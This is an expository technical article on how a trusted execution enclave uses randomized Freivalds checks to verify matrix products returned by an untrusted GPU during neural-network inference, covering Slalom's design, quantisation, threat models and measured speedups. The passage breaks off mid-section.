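# How a secure enclave checks neural-network computations returned by an untrusted accelerator

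## What the enclave offloads and what it must verify

Inference, the running of a trained neural network on new data, consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do far faster than ordinary processors. However, anyone who controls the machine around an ordinary GPU, such as a cloud operator or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, can read and change those numbers. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine can neither read nor alter, but it is much slower than a GPU. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) ran MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, at 16 images a second in an enclave and 900 a second on the GPU next to it.

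In Slalom, the enclave controls the inference, sends the large multiplications to the GPU, and checks each product before using it. Many later designs divide the work the same way. This division is worthwhile only if the enclave can detect a wrong product without redoing the multiplication.

### Enclaves and attestation

Intel makes two kinds of enclave. According to Intel, SGX isolates a single program, while TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the software that manages the host. For neural networks, the main difference is memory. The SGX processors of 2018 had 128 MB of protected memory, but VGG16, a standard image network of the time, takes about 550 MB. A program that needs more than the protected memory has to swap encrypted pages in and out, which is very slow. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues,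 2026) puts the protected memory of virtual-machine enclaves at up to terabytes. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel will drop SGX after its next server processors and concentrate on TDX. Even with more memory, a CPU is slower than a GPU, so there is still reason to offload the computation.

A remote user cannot see whether a server runs an enclave or what program is in it, so remote attestation supplies evidence of both. In *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture for remote attestation, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party uses that appraisal to decide whether to trust the attester. For an enclave, the evidence is a signed report containing a measurement of the loaded program, such as a hash. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which applies the same division of labour to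 training, relies on attestation to establish that the checking code runs as specified.

The attestation report covers only the enclave, not the GPU, its driver or its memory. Some recent GPUs have a confidential mode and their own attestation, but the designs discussed here don't use them. A user therefore has reason to trust a GPU's result only if the attested program in the enclave has checked it.

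### One inference, layer by layer

A neural network is a sequence of layers. A linear layer multiplies its input values, called activations, by a weight matrix W that is fixed after training. If the activations are written as a row x, the output is y = xW, so each output value is a weighted sum of the inputs. The network then applies a non-linear function σ, commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without such functions, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix.

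The two kinds of step differ enormously in cost. Multiplying one row of m activations by an m-by-n matrix takes m × n multiplications, whereas ReLU needs one comparison for each of the n outputs. For VGG16 on a single CPU thread, Tramèr and Boneh found that the non-linear steps took about 1.5% of the computation. The enclave can keep those and still hand over nearly all the work. Layer i then goes as follows:

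1. The enclave holds the activations xᵢ and sends them to the GPU.
2. The GPU, which has Wᵢ in its own memory, returns a claimed product yᵢ.
3. The enclave tests whether yᵢ = xᵢWᵢ. If the test fails, it stops and releases no answer.
4. If the test passes, the enclave computes xᵢ₊₁ = σ(yᵢ) and starts on the next layer.

After the last layer, the user receives the output over an encrypted connection. In Slalom, the test in step 3 is a Freivalds check, which multiplies both sides by a secret random vector and compares the much smaller results.

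The enclave and the GPU exchange over 50 MB of data per image for VGG16. On a TDX machine, external devices cannot reach the enclave's private memory, so the enclave first copies data into a shared region, and the data then crosses the PCIe bus to the GPU. Results return by the same route. The attacker can write to the shared region, so a result tested there could change before the enclave uses it. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) gives a safe order of operations for a related protocol. The verifier fixes the bytes of the operands and the claimed product before drawing its random vectors, and afterwards uses exactly the bytes it tested.

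Large language models fit this scheme less well. Their projection and feed-forward layers still consist mainly of multiplications by fixed weights, but their attention modules, which relate each token of text to the preceding ones, multiply activations by other activations. These modules then apply softmax, a non-linear function that exponentiates and normalises whole matrices of scores, and those matrices grow with the square of the prompt length. When Chen and colleagues timed the basic division of labour on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with prompts of between 1,000 and 6,000 tokens, the transfers and the enclave's softmax became major parts of the delay.

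### Whole numbers in place of fractions

Neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, and each operation rounds its result. Two processors that correctly add the same terms in a different order can therefore get slightly different sums. A test for exact equality would then reject correct results, so Slalom first converts all values to integers.

This conversion, quantisation, multiplies each input and weight by a fixed power of two and rounds to the nearest integer. Slalom uses 2⁸ = 256, so an activation of 0.7133 becomes 183 and a weight of −0.25 becomes −64. Their product, −11,712, carries the factor 256 twice, so the enclave divides by 256 once and rounds again, giving −46. This represents −46/256, or about −0.180, while the true product is about −0.178. The loss of accuracy is small in practice, with VGG16 falling from 71.0% to 70.6% on the ImageNet test images.

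The whole numbers are then treated as elements of a finite field, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime p. Slalom uses p = 2²⁴ − 3 = 16,777,213, so −11,712 becomes 16,765,501. Because p is prime, every number except zero has a multiplicative inverse, as with ordinary fractions, and the proofs behind the Freivalds check need that property. The prime must also be large enough that no genuine value in the network wraps around. This value of p suits the hardware because standard single-precision numbers represent every integer up to 2²⁴ exactly.

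Each product now has one correct value, and any other value is an error. That value is correct for the quantised network, which computes a slightly different function from the original.

### Who might return a wrong product

Published designs have similar threat models. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) give a full version in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. The attacker controls the operating system, the system memory and the GPU, and can watch, intercept and modify everything that passes between GPU and enclave. The attacker also knows the network's architecture and every detail of the checking protocol, but not the contents of enclave memory, which include the secret random numbers used for checking. Saini et al. and Chen et al. both exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory access patterns. Chen et al.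 also exclude denial of service, because an operator can always switch the machine off.

Recent hardware attacks weaken the assumption that enclave memory is secure. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a $159 device that sits on a server's memory bus and silently discards writes. In TDX's default mode, they used it to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and dump its memory. They also made a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with under $1,000 of equipment. Intel (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope in its notice on *TEE.fail*. But many people deploy enclaves because they do not want to trust the operator, as Chuang and colleagues point out, and the operator has physical access to the machine. An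 attacker who gets this far does not need to fool a check on GPU results, because they can read the secret vector or run a fake enclave that checks nothing. The guarantees are therefore much stronger against a remote intruder than against someone who can open the server.

Within the threat model, a wrong product can result from a hardware fault or a deliberate attack. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a faulty processor producing incorrect results without any indication from the hardware. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices and warns that a single bad device used for inference can affect thousands of users. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can also cause errors by flipping bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, which cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%.

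A provider may also cheat to save money by serving a small model while billing for a large one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B, or a heavily quantised version, served in place of the 405-billion-parameter model. Some evidence of this in the market comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. Such fingerprints are probabilistic, and the paper notes that a mismatch does not establish the operator's intent.

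Finally, an attacker may want a particular wrong answer. Saini and colleagues mention subtle changes that bypass a security filter or cause a misclassification that benefits the attacker.

A check should be judged against the attacker, who may need to alter only one answer. Suppose the enclave recomputes a random 1% of inferences. A provider who cheats on 1,000 of them would escape detection with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, but an attacker who alters one answer would escape 99% of the time. A cost-cutting provider can also lower its risk by cheating on fewer requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats substitution on a small share of requests as the hard case for outside auditors, since it still saves money. Faults and cost-cutting produce errors without regard to the check, whereas an attacker who knows the protocol will choose the error it is least likely to catch. Detection rates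 measured on random errors are therefore very weak evidence of how well a check catches attackers. A bound that holds for every possible error covers attackers, faulty chips and cost-cutting providers.

### What a check has to guarantee

Tramèr and Boneh call the requirement t-integrity. A scheme for evaluating a network F has t-integrity if, for every input x and every feasible strategy of the untrusted server, the probability that the enclave outputs a value other than F(x) instead of aborting is less than t.

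The probability comes from the enclave's own secret random choices, so the bound holds no matter how often or how cleverly the server cheats. t bounds the chance that the enclave accepts a wrong answer, which is different from the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If a server cheats every time, every accepted answer is wrong, but the enclave accepts very few of them. An attacker can still force an abort at any time, which leaves the user with no answer rather than a false one.

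The attacker has one chance per offloaded layer to get a wrong product accepted. If each layer's check has soundness error ε, meaning that it accepts a wrong product with probability at most ε, then the probability of accepting any wrong product across n layers is at most nε. Slalom aims for 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer, which gives at most about 1 in 22 billion for a 50-layer network.

The definition needs two more conditions, because an enclave that always aborted would satisfy it. First, the enclave must output F(x) when the server is honest. This is straightforward with exact arithmetic, but floating-point checks risk rejecting correct results. Second, for efficiency, the enclave must do less computation during an inference than it would need to evaluate F itself. Tramèr and Boneh count only this online work, not preparation done beforehand.

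The efficiency condition is hard to meet. General cryptographic proofs of correct computation need no enclave, but SafetyNets, one such system from 2017, processed about 13 inputs a second on a four-layer speech network. Tramèr and Boneh's enclave processed over 3,500 a second with the same network running entirely inside it. For anyone who already has an enclave, running the whole network there would be faster than having the GPU produce a proof of that kind.

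### Correct results, hidden inputs, hidden weights

Integrity is a separate goal from secrecy, which may mean hiding the user's input, the model's weights, or both from the GPU. To hide an input x, Slalom's enclave adds a random vector r and sends x + r to the GPU. The GPU returns (x + r)W, and the enclave subtracts rW, which it computed in advance, to recover xW. Modulo p, x + r is indistinguishable from random numbers to anyone without r, so the operator learns nothing about x. But the operator can still return a wrong result, and subtracting rW does not correct it, so the enclave needs a separate check to detect the error. That check hides nothing, and *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* permits its own matrix check only where the protocol already allows the GPU to see both matrices. Neither the random vector nor the check hides W, which the GPU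 in Slalom needs in the clear.

What the enclave must protect depends on who owns the model and who owns the machine. Saini and colleagues study a company that installs a proprietary model on a customer's hardware. The customer, who owns the GPU, is the adversary, and the company wants to keep the weights secret as well as detect tampering. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the enclave gives the GPU only weights masked using a secret and then recovers the true output.

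In a cloud service, the provider typically owns both the model and the GPU, or the model is public, so the weights do not need to be hidden from the server. The remote user needs protection, and for this user the enclave must also be tied to a particular W. Otherwise, a provider could load a model that takes less compute into both the enclave and the GPU and still pass every test, because each product would be correct for the substituted weights. Slalom's enclave therefore returns the answer with a publicly verifiable commitment to the model it used, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.

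## Testing a matrix product with a random vector

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a matrix product that takes far less work than computing the product. In the university course notes *CSE525*, Alexandrova and Lei (2013) count it among the first published uses of randomness in algorithms.

Suppose a GPU returns a matrix C as the product of A and B, where all three have n rows and n columns. The enclave then carries out a Freivalds check:

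1. It draws a check vector s, a column of n random numbers, choosing each one independently and uniformly from a set S.
2. It multiplies B by s, and then A by the result, which gives A(Bs).
3. It multiplies C by s.
4. It accepts C if Cs and A(Bs) agree in every entry, and otherwise rejects it.

Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a column takes n² multiplications. The check does this three times, so it takes 3n² in total. To compute A(Bs), the enclave multiplies B by s first, then multiplies A by the resulting column. Computing (AB)s would give the same column but require the full product AB, which takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. For n = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing AB takes about 69 billion.

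Some methods multiply matrices in fewer than n³ steps, but for large enough matrices the check takes fewer steps than any of them. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the best possible method needs about n^2.25 operations. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the proof comes with a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, in which case checking a very large product might have had little advantage over recomputing it.

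### Why a wrong product rarely passes

If C is correct, then Cs equals A(Bs) for every s, so the enclave never rejects a correct product and can only err by accepting a wrong one. This holds for exact arithmetic, such as Slalom's whole numbers modulo a prime, but not for floating-point arithmetic, where rounding errors can make the two sides differ.

To see how often that happens, let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors. The difference between Cs and A(Bs) is Ds, so the enclave accepts C exactly when every entry of Ds is zero. If C is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry. Call it d, and say that it stands in row i and column j. Entry i of Ds is then

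d·sⱼ + r,

where r is the sum of the other entries in that row of D, each multiplied by its own entry of s.

Suppose the enclave draws sⱼ last. Then r is already fixed, and the sum is zero only if sⱼ = −r/d. At most one member of S has this value, so the enclave draws it with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of members of S. This bound holds for every r, so it holds overall. A wrong product passes only if every entry of Ds is zero, including entry i, so the soundness error is at most 1/|S|.

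The proof divides by d, which is why Slalom works modulo a prime. Processors naturally compute modulo 2⁶⁴, where the proof fails. If one entry of C is wrong by 2⁶³, the check misses the error whenever the matching entry of s is even, which happens half the time even if the enclave draws the entries of s from all 2⁶⁴ possible values. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* uses the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 because arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴ would break its design's error bound. The proof needs no division when S = {0, 1}, because the two choices of sⱼ give sums that differ by d, so they cannot both be zero. L’Hostis (2014) therefore states the bound of 1/2 for matrices over any ring, a more general number system in which division may be impossible.

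### Repeating the check

The enclave can lower the soundness error by repeating the check with k independent vectors and rejecting C if any check fails. A wrong product then passes with probability at most |S|⁻ᵏ, and the checking takes k times as much computation. In exact arithmetic, a correct product still passes every check. The vectors must be independent because repeating the check with the same s gives the same result.

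Enlarging S usually takes less computation than adding repetitions. To reach an error bound of 2⁻⁴⁰ with S = {0, 1}, the enclave needs 40 repetitions. Tramèr and Boneh reach it with two repetitions by drawing from the whole numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. A single check with 2⁴⁰ possible values would be enough in theory, but their enclave computes with double-precision numbers, which represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, and the product of a 24-bit value and a 40-bit value can exceed that.

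The measured speedup from checking a product is much smaller than the reduction in multiplications. Inside an SGX enclave, Tramèr and Boneh verified products of square matrices up to 2,048 wide only 4 to 8 times faster than they could compute them, although two repetitions of the check at the largest size need about 1/340 as many multiplications. Memory access probably explains much of the gap, because a good multiplication routine uses each number many times after loading it, while a check uses it only once or twice. On the same processor outside the enclave, verification became 10 to 100 times faster than computation as the matrices grew.

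### A worked example

Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row. Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The GPU returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with 51 in place of 50.

If the enclave draws s = (1, 1), then Bs = (11, 15) and A(Bs) = (41, 93). But Cs = (41, 94), so the enclave rejects C. With S = {0, 1} there are only four vectors it could have drawn:

| s | A(Bs) | Cs | Outcome |
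|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | wrong product passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | wrong product passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | enclave rejects |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | enclave rejects |

The error matrix is D = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], so Ds = (0, s₂), and the enclave misses the error exactly when s₂ = 0. With S = {0, 1}, that happens half the time, as the bound allows. If the enclave instead draws from all the numbers modulo Slalom's prime, the chance that s₂ is zero is about 1 in 16.8 million. The size of the error makes no difference, so the enclave would have missed it with the same vectors if the GPU had returned 5,000,000 instead of 50.

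Every entry of C contributes to the result of a Freivalds check, so the same bound on the chance of missing an error applies whether one entry is wrong or all of them are. An enclave that instead recomputed one randomly chosen entry of C would find the error in the earlier example a quarter of the time, but in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix it would find a single wrong entry once in 16.8 million attempts. In *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) put the number of operations needed to find a single error reliably by such sampling at about n³, as many as the ordinary multiplication takes.

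### Errors chosen by an attacker

The proof requires only that D is not zero and that the attacker chose it without knowing s. Even if the attacker knows A, B, S and the whole procedure, and has unlimited time to look for the best error, the chance of success is at most 1/|S| per check.

Some errors come closer to the bound than others. When S contains every number modulo p, a wrong product passes with probability exactly p⁻ʳ, where r is the rank of D, its number of linearly independent rows. The attacker's best choice is therefore an error of rank one, such as a single wrong entry. Random errors are much easier to catch. Suppose someone tests the check with S = {0, 1} on 100-by-100 matrices and fills D with random numbers modulo a large prime. Almost always, only the all-zero vector misses such an error, and the enclave draws that vector with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whereas the same check misses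 a single wrong entry half the time.

The check gives no protection, however large S is, if the attacker knows s before returning C. In the worked example with s = (3, 10), A(Bs) = (277, 629). The attacker adds 10 to the first entry of the product's second row and subtracts 3 from the second, which gives C = [[19, 22], [53, 47]]. The changes contribute 10 × 3 − 3 × 10 = 0, so Cs is also (277, 629) and the wrong product passes. In a larger matrix, the attacker can choose all but one of the entries in each row freely and use the remaining one to cancel the difference.

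Fixed checksums have the same weakness. The Huang–Abraham scheme, which detects hardware faults in matrix products, compares row and column sums. Comparing row sums is a Freivalds check in which s is always a column of ones. The matrix [[20, 21], [42, 51]] has the same row and column sums as the true product in the example, although every entry is wrong. According to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017), the number of checksum constraints grows in proportion to n but the number of entries grows with n², so larger matrices allow more errors that the checksums miss.

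Bennett and colleagues describe a deterministic check that is faster than multiplication and needs no secret, but it relies on C having few wrong entries. That assumption may be reasonable for errors from a noisy connection, but an attacker has no reason to limit the number of wrong entries.

The enclave must therefore draw s unpredictably, keep it in protected memory, and test its own copy of C. If it draws a fresh vector for each check, the attacker learns nothing useful from earlier acceptances and rejections. Reusing a vector saves work, but the vector must then stay secret for longer.

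A verifier that cannot keep the random vector secret can derive it from a hash of the claimed output, a technique known as a Fiat–Shamir challenge. Any change to the output then also changes the vector. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) uses this method in its adversarial mode for published hardware benchmarks, which any reader should be able to verify later. The method caught corruptions that had passed a check with a published seed. However, an attacker can try false outputs in private until one passes, so the soundness error has to be much smaller than with a secret vector. An enclave can keep the vector secret, so it does not need this method.

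### Rectangular products and batches

The proof does not require A, B and C to be square, so the check also works for the rectangular matrices that neural networks usually multiply. *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) states the check for rectangular matrices, with the same three matrix-by-vector products and the same bound.

For a linear layer with m inputs and n outputs, let X contain the activations for a batch of b inputs, one per row. The GPU returns Y as the product XW. The enclave draws a vector s of length n and compares Ys with X(Ws). Computing Ws takes mn multiplications, X(Ws) takes bm and Ys takes bn, so the check takes mn + b(m + n), while the product itself takes bmn. For a layer with m = n = 4,096, the batch size makes an enormous difference:

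| Inputs in the batch | Multiplications to compute XW | Multiplications to check Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | just under 1 |
| 32 | 537 million | 17.0 million | 32 |
| 512 | 8.6 billion | 21.0 million | 410 |
| 8,192 | 137 billion | 83.9 million | 1,638 |

For a single input, the check saves no work, because computing Ws alone takes as many multiplications as computing xW. This is a problem for language models, which process a prompt's tokens as a batch but generate the answer one token at a time. During generation, each layer has only a single row to multiply unless the server combines requests from several users.

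The simplest remedy is to compute Ws in advance, since W does not change between inputs. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different one for users who have no enclave. It starts with a check vector that has only t non-zero entries, so the check skips most of W. This alone is unsafe, because the check misses an error in just one of the n outputs with probability 1 − t/n. *Maverick* therefore applies an error-correcting code, which turns any non-zero error into a longer vector with many non-zero entries, and samples a few entries of the longer vector. The encoded weights contain no secret, and anyone can prepare or verify them once for all users. For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, the user's computing time fell from 135 milliseconds for the multiplication to 7.3 milliseconds, including the time to hide the input from the server.

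For a batch of b inputs, the enclave can also multiply by the random vector on the left. In Tramèr and Boneh's version, it draws a random row s of length b and compares (sX)W with sY. The enclave thus mixes the b inputs into one, runs the layer once on the mixture, and compares the result with the same mixture of the claimed outputs. For an ordinary matrix, this takes the same number of multiplications as before, and it works for any linear layer, even if the program never writes out the matrix W. Unlike the test with Ys, which has one entry for each input, this test can't show which input received a wrong output, only that at least one did.

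### Convolutions

Image networks consist largely of convolutions, which slide small filters across a picture. The input has h × w positions, with c numbers, called channels, at each. At every position, a filter computes a weighted sum over a k-by-k patch across all c channels, so a layer with f filters takes h·w·k²·c·f multiplications. A program can compute the convolution as a matrix product by copying each patch into a row of a large matrix and multiplying that by the matrix of filters. One picture supplies h × w rows, so the enclave does not need to wait for a batch of pictures.

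To check a claimed output y, the enclave draws s with one random number for each filter and tests whether

Conv(x, Ws) = ys.

On the left side, Ws is a single filter, the sum of all f filters weighted by the entries of s. The enclave runs this filter over the picture x. On the right side, the enclave combines the f claimed outputs at each position with the same weights. Combining the filters takes k²·c·f multiplications, running the combined filter takes h·w·k²·c, and combining the outputs takes h·w·f.

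For a picture of 56 by 56 positions with 256 channels, and 256 filters of size 3 by 3, the convolution takes 1.85 billion multiplications and the check takes 8.6 million, about 215 times fewer. The reduction cannot exceed a factor of f, the number of filters, because the enclave still has to run one filter over the whole picture. For a batch of pictures, Tramèr and Boneh reduce this work by mixing the pictures into one before applying the mixed filter. An error can then cancel in either mixing step, so the soundness error of this double check is at most 2/|S|.

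Depthwise convolutions, which MobileNet uses to save computation, apply a separate filter to each channel. Mixing these filters saves nothing, because each reads a different channel, so the mixed filter is as large as all of them together. For a single picture, checking such a layer without values prepared in advance takes at least as much computation as running it. Tramèr and Boneh also tested a version of MobileNet with no non-linear function between each depthwise convolution and the 1-by-1 convolution that follows it. Two linear steps in a row form one linear step, so a single check can cover both.

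### Non-linear steps and the choice of operands

The check works because mixing the outputs of a linear layer gives the same result as mixing its weights or inputs first. ReLU does not have this property. If 3 and −3 are mixed by adding them, applying ReLU before the addition gives 3, while applying it afterwards gives 0. An enclave that compared the two would reject correct results, so Slalom keeps functions like ReLU in the enclave. Chen and colleagues send the exponentials in a language model's softmax to the GPU, so they need a different test for that step.

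A Freivalds check tests only whether Y = XW. It passes when the product is correct, even if X did not come from the user or W is not from the promised model. The enclave therefore has to keep W in protected memory or check the copy it reads from ordinary memory against a hash it recorded when it loaded the model. The hash alone is not enough to run the check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor who holds only a commitment to secret weights cannot multiply those weights by a random vector, and needs the weights themselves or some further proof.

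The activations are easier to secure because the enclave already holds the input to every layer. As long as the enclave uses its own copy of x, the test is as likely to catch a GPU that multiplies the right weights by the wrong input as one that makes any other error.

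## Precomputing the check and running it in an enclave

A Freivalds check on a single row of activations saves work only if the enclave already has Ws. If the weights don't change between inferences, the enclave can draw s and compute Ws once, before any user sends an input, and keep both. Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019, was the first full system for offloading a neural network's linear layers from an enclave, and much of its speed comes from this precomputed check.

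### What the enclave stores

For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, the check vector s has n entries and the product Ws has m. When the GPU returns a claimed output y for an input x, the enclave tests whether

y·s = x·(Ws).

The dot means the enclave multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The left side takes n multiplications and the right side takes m, so one repetition requires |x| + |y| multiplications, one for each input and output of the layer. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for computing xW.

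With W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and s = (3, 10), the enclave computes Ws = (75, 101) during setup. Later it sends the GPU the activations x = (1, 2), and the GPU returns y = (19, 22). The enclave accepts because y·s = 57 + 220 = 277 and x·(Ws) = 75 + 202 = 277. If the GPU had returned (19, 23), y·s would have been 287, and the enclave would have rejected the result. For the next input, x = (3, 4), the enclave reuses s and Ws, and checks that y·s equals x·(Ws) = 225 + 404 = 629.

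Computing Ws early does not change the soundness error. The two sides of the check differ by (y − xW)·s. If the attacker chose y without knowing s, then by Freivalds' argument this difference is zero for a wrong y with probability at most 1/|S|.

The method needs fixed weights and a verifier that can keep a secret across multiple checks. An enclave can keep the secret on the attacker's own machine, but a user's computer can also serve as the verifier. In *CommitLLM*, a protocol that LambdaClass developed with the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, the user's computer prepares secret check vectors from a model's public weights and later audits the provider's work. A full audit of one token from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

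The precomputed check also works for convolutions. The enclave never has to write out the convolution's matrix, which would be enormous and mostly zeros. Ws is the gradient of y·s with respect to x, so the back-propagation routines for training networks can compute it. For the earlier example of 256 filters on a 56-by-56 picture, one repetition takes 1.6 million multiplications, down from 8.6 million without precomputation.

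Once the enclave has Ws, it no longer needs W. It must compute Ws itself, which means reading all the weights once, but it can read them in pieces and discard each piece afterwards. A GPU that later uses different weights will fail the test, because Ws was computed from the right ones. For a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, setup takes mn multiplications per repetition, the same number as running the layer on one row. The enclave therefore makes up for the setup work within a few inferences.

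For VGG16, Tramèr and Boneh cut the memory the model needs in the enclave from 550 MB to 36 MB. The 36 MB matches storing one product per layer, with the same s used for every layer, since the layer inputs total 9.1 million values at four bytes each. Two repetitions of the check would need about 73 MB plus the check vectors themselves, which is close to the limit of the hardware they used. Intel's *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)* puts the usable part of a 128 MB reservation at 96 MB.

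The memory saved depends on the network. VGG16's three fully connected layers hold 124 million of its 138 million weights but add almost nothing to the number of inputs. MobileNet has 4.2 million weights and 5.5 million layer inputs, so storing Ws takes more memory than storing W. The saving is much larger for language models. Each weight matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes either 4,096 or 14,336 inputs, so the whole model needs about 1.25 million stored numbers per repetition.

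### Slalom's parameters

Tramèr and Boneh wanted to run exact integer arithmetic on floating-point hardware, because Intel processors have much faster vector instructions for floating-point numbers than for integers. Single precision can represent every integer exactly up to 2²⁴, and double precision up to 2⁵³. These limits explain most of their parameters.

Because each product carries the scale of 2⁸ twice, the scale uses 16 of the 24 bits and leaves eight for the size of the real value. A scale of 2⁹ would leave only six. With 2⁸, every value in the tested networks stayed below 2²⁴, and the chosen prime, 2²⁴ − 3, is the largest one under that limit. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most half a percentage point, from 70.7% to 70.5% for MobileNet and from 76.9% to 76.4% for the 50-layer ResNet.

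The check runs in double precision, which represents integers exactly up to 2⁵³. Each output is below 2²⁴ and each entry of s is at most 2¹⁹, so their product is at most 2⁴³. The enclave can therefore sum 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such products before it has to reduce the result modulo p.

Entries of 40 bits would overflow double precision, so Slalom uses k = 2 repetitions with these smaller entries. Each entry is one of the 2²⁰ + 1 integers from −2¹⁹ to 2¹⁹, so a wrong output passes both repetitions with probability at most 1/(2²⁰ + 1)², just under 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Multiplying by 50 layers gives the earlier figure of 1 in 22 billion. More repetitions would allow smaller entries and fewer reductions modulo p, but Tramèr and Boneh found that the extra dot products added more computation than the fewer reductions saved.

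Fixed scaling of this kind suits small image networks, whose values stay in a narrow range. For language models, Merbaum and colleagues use a 31-bit field and choose a new scale for each layer's inputs so that no result wraps around. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. Exact checking therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly even in large models, at least when the enclave or client handles the non-linear steps.

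### Measured speedups

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on an Intel Core i7-6700, a desktop processor with SGX, paired with an Nvidia TITAN XP GPU. The enclave used a single thread. They compared Slalom with running the whole network inside the same enclave.

VGG16 gained the most, with up to 20.3 times as many images per second. VGG16 does not fit in the enclave's memory, so the baseline had to keep swapping pages, but this probably explains little of the gain. The speedup was still 19.5 times on the same processor outside the enclave, where memory was not short.

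MobileNet ran only 3.6 times faster because its designers had already removed most of the arithmetic from each layer, while the amount of arithmetic in the check depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. A depthwise convolution with 3-by-3 filters takes nine multiplications per output, and two repetitions of the check take four, two for the input and two for the output. Checking such a layer instead of computing it can therefore save little more than half of the multiplications. The speedup rose to 6.4 times for the modified MobileNet, in which one check covers a depthwise convolution and the 1-by-1 convolution after it.

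The ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, sped up by a factor of 6.6 to 14.4. The speedup usually grew with depth, because the deeper versions repeat the layers with the most channels, where checking saves the most work. Only the 50-layer version had trained weights, which affects accuracy but not speed.

Slalom is still far slower than an unprotected GPU. By Tramèr and Boneh's figures, it would run the standard MobileNet at about 58 images a second, compared with 900 for the GPU alone. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster one would have helped very little. Using the GPU so lightly also kept the average power draw to an estimated 35.5 watts, against 30 watts for the enclave alone, which makes Slalom 3.4 to 17.1 times more energy-efficient than the baseline.

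### The cost of hiding inputs

Slalom can also hide each layer's input by adding a random vector r and later subtracting rW from the result. Adding hiding to checking reduced the speedup from 20.3 to 10.7 times for VGG16 and from 6.4 to 4.1 times for the modified MobileNet. The ResNets had speedups of 4.4 to 9.0 times, but the code for that test did not use properly constructed values of rW, so the test measured only speed.

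Part of the slowdown comes from communication. Without hiding, the GPU can run the entire network, including ReLU, and return the outputs of all the linear layers at the end. The enclave then checks each product in order and applies ReLU itself. With hiding, the GPU receives only masked values and cannot apply ReLU to them, so the data has to return to the enclave after every layer. The GPU must also compute modulo p in double precision, because the masked values fill the whole range up to p. Finally, the enclave has to load a stored rW for every layer. For VGG16, this is 13.6 million numbers per image, or about 54 MB at four bytes each.

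These speedups don't include the time spent on preparation. Computing rW takes as much work as running the linear layers inside the enclave, and the enclave needs a new r for every image. Hiding the inputs therefore moves work to quiet periods, which helps a service whose requests arrive in bursts but not one that is always busy. In *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024), Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues tried to reduce this work by building the masks from reusable public values. Merbaum and colleagues later showed that one version of this method can leak information about the user's input.

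The enclave cannot safely reuse r. The GPU receives x + r, so if two inputs share the same mask, it can subtract one masked input from the other to get the difference between the inputs. Saini and colleagues found a similar weakness in designs that send the GPU fresh combinations of a few stored secret vectors. The check vector s is safer to reuse because the enclave never sends the GPU s or anything masked with it.

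### Using the same check vector again

The attacker still learns something about s. If the enclave stops and releases no answer, the attacker knows the check failed and can try again. Suppose the attacker submits q wrong outputs against the same k check vectors and learns of every rejection.

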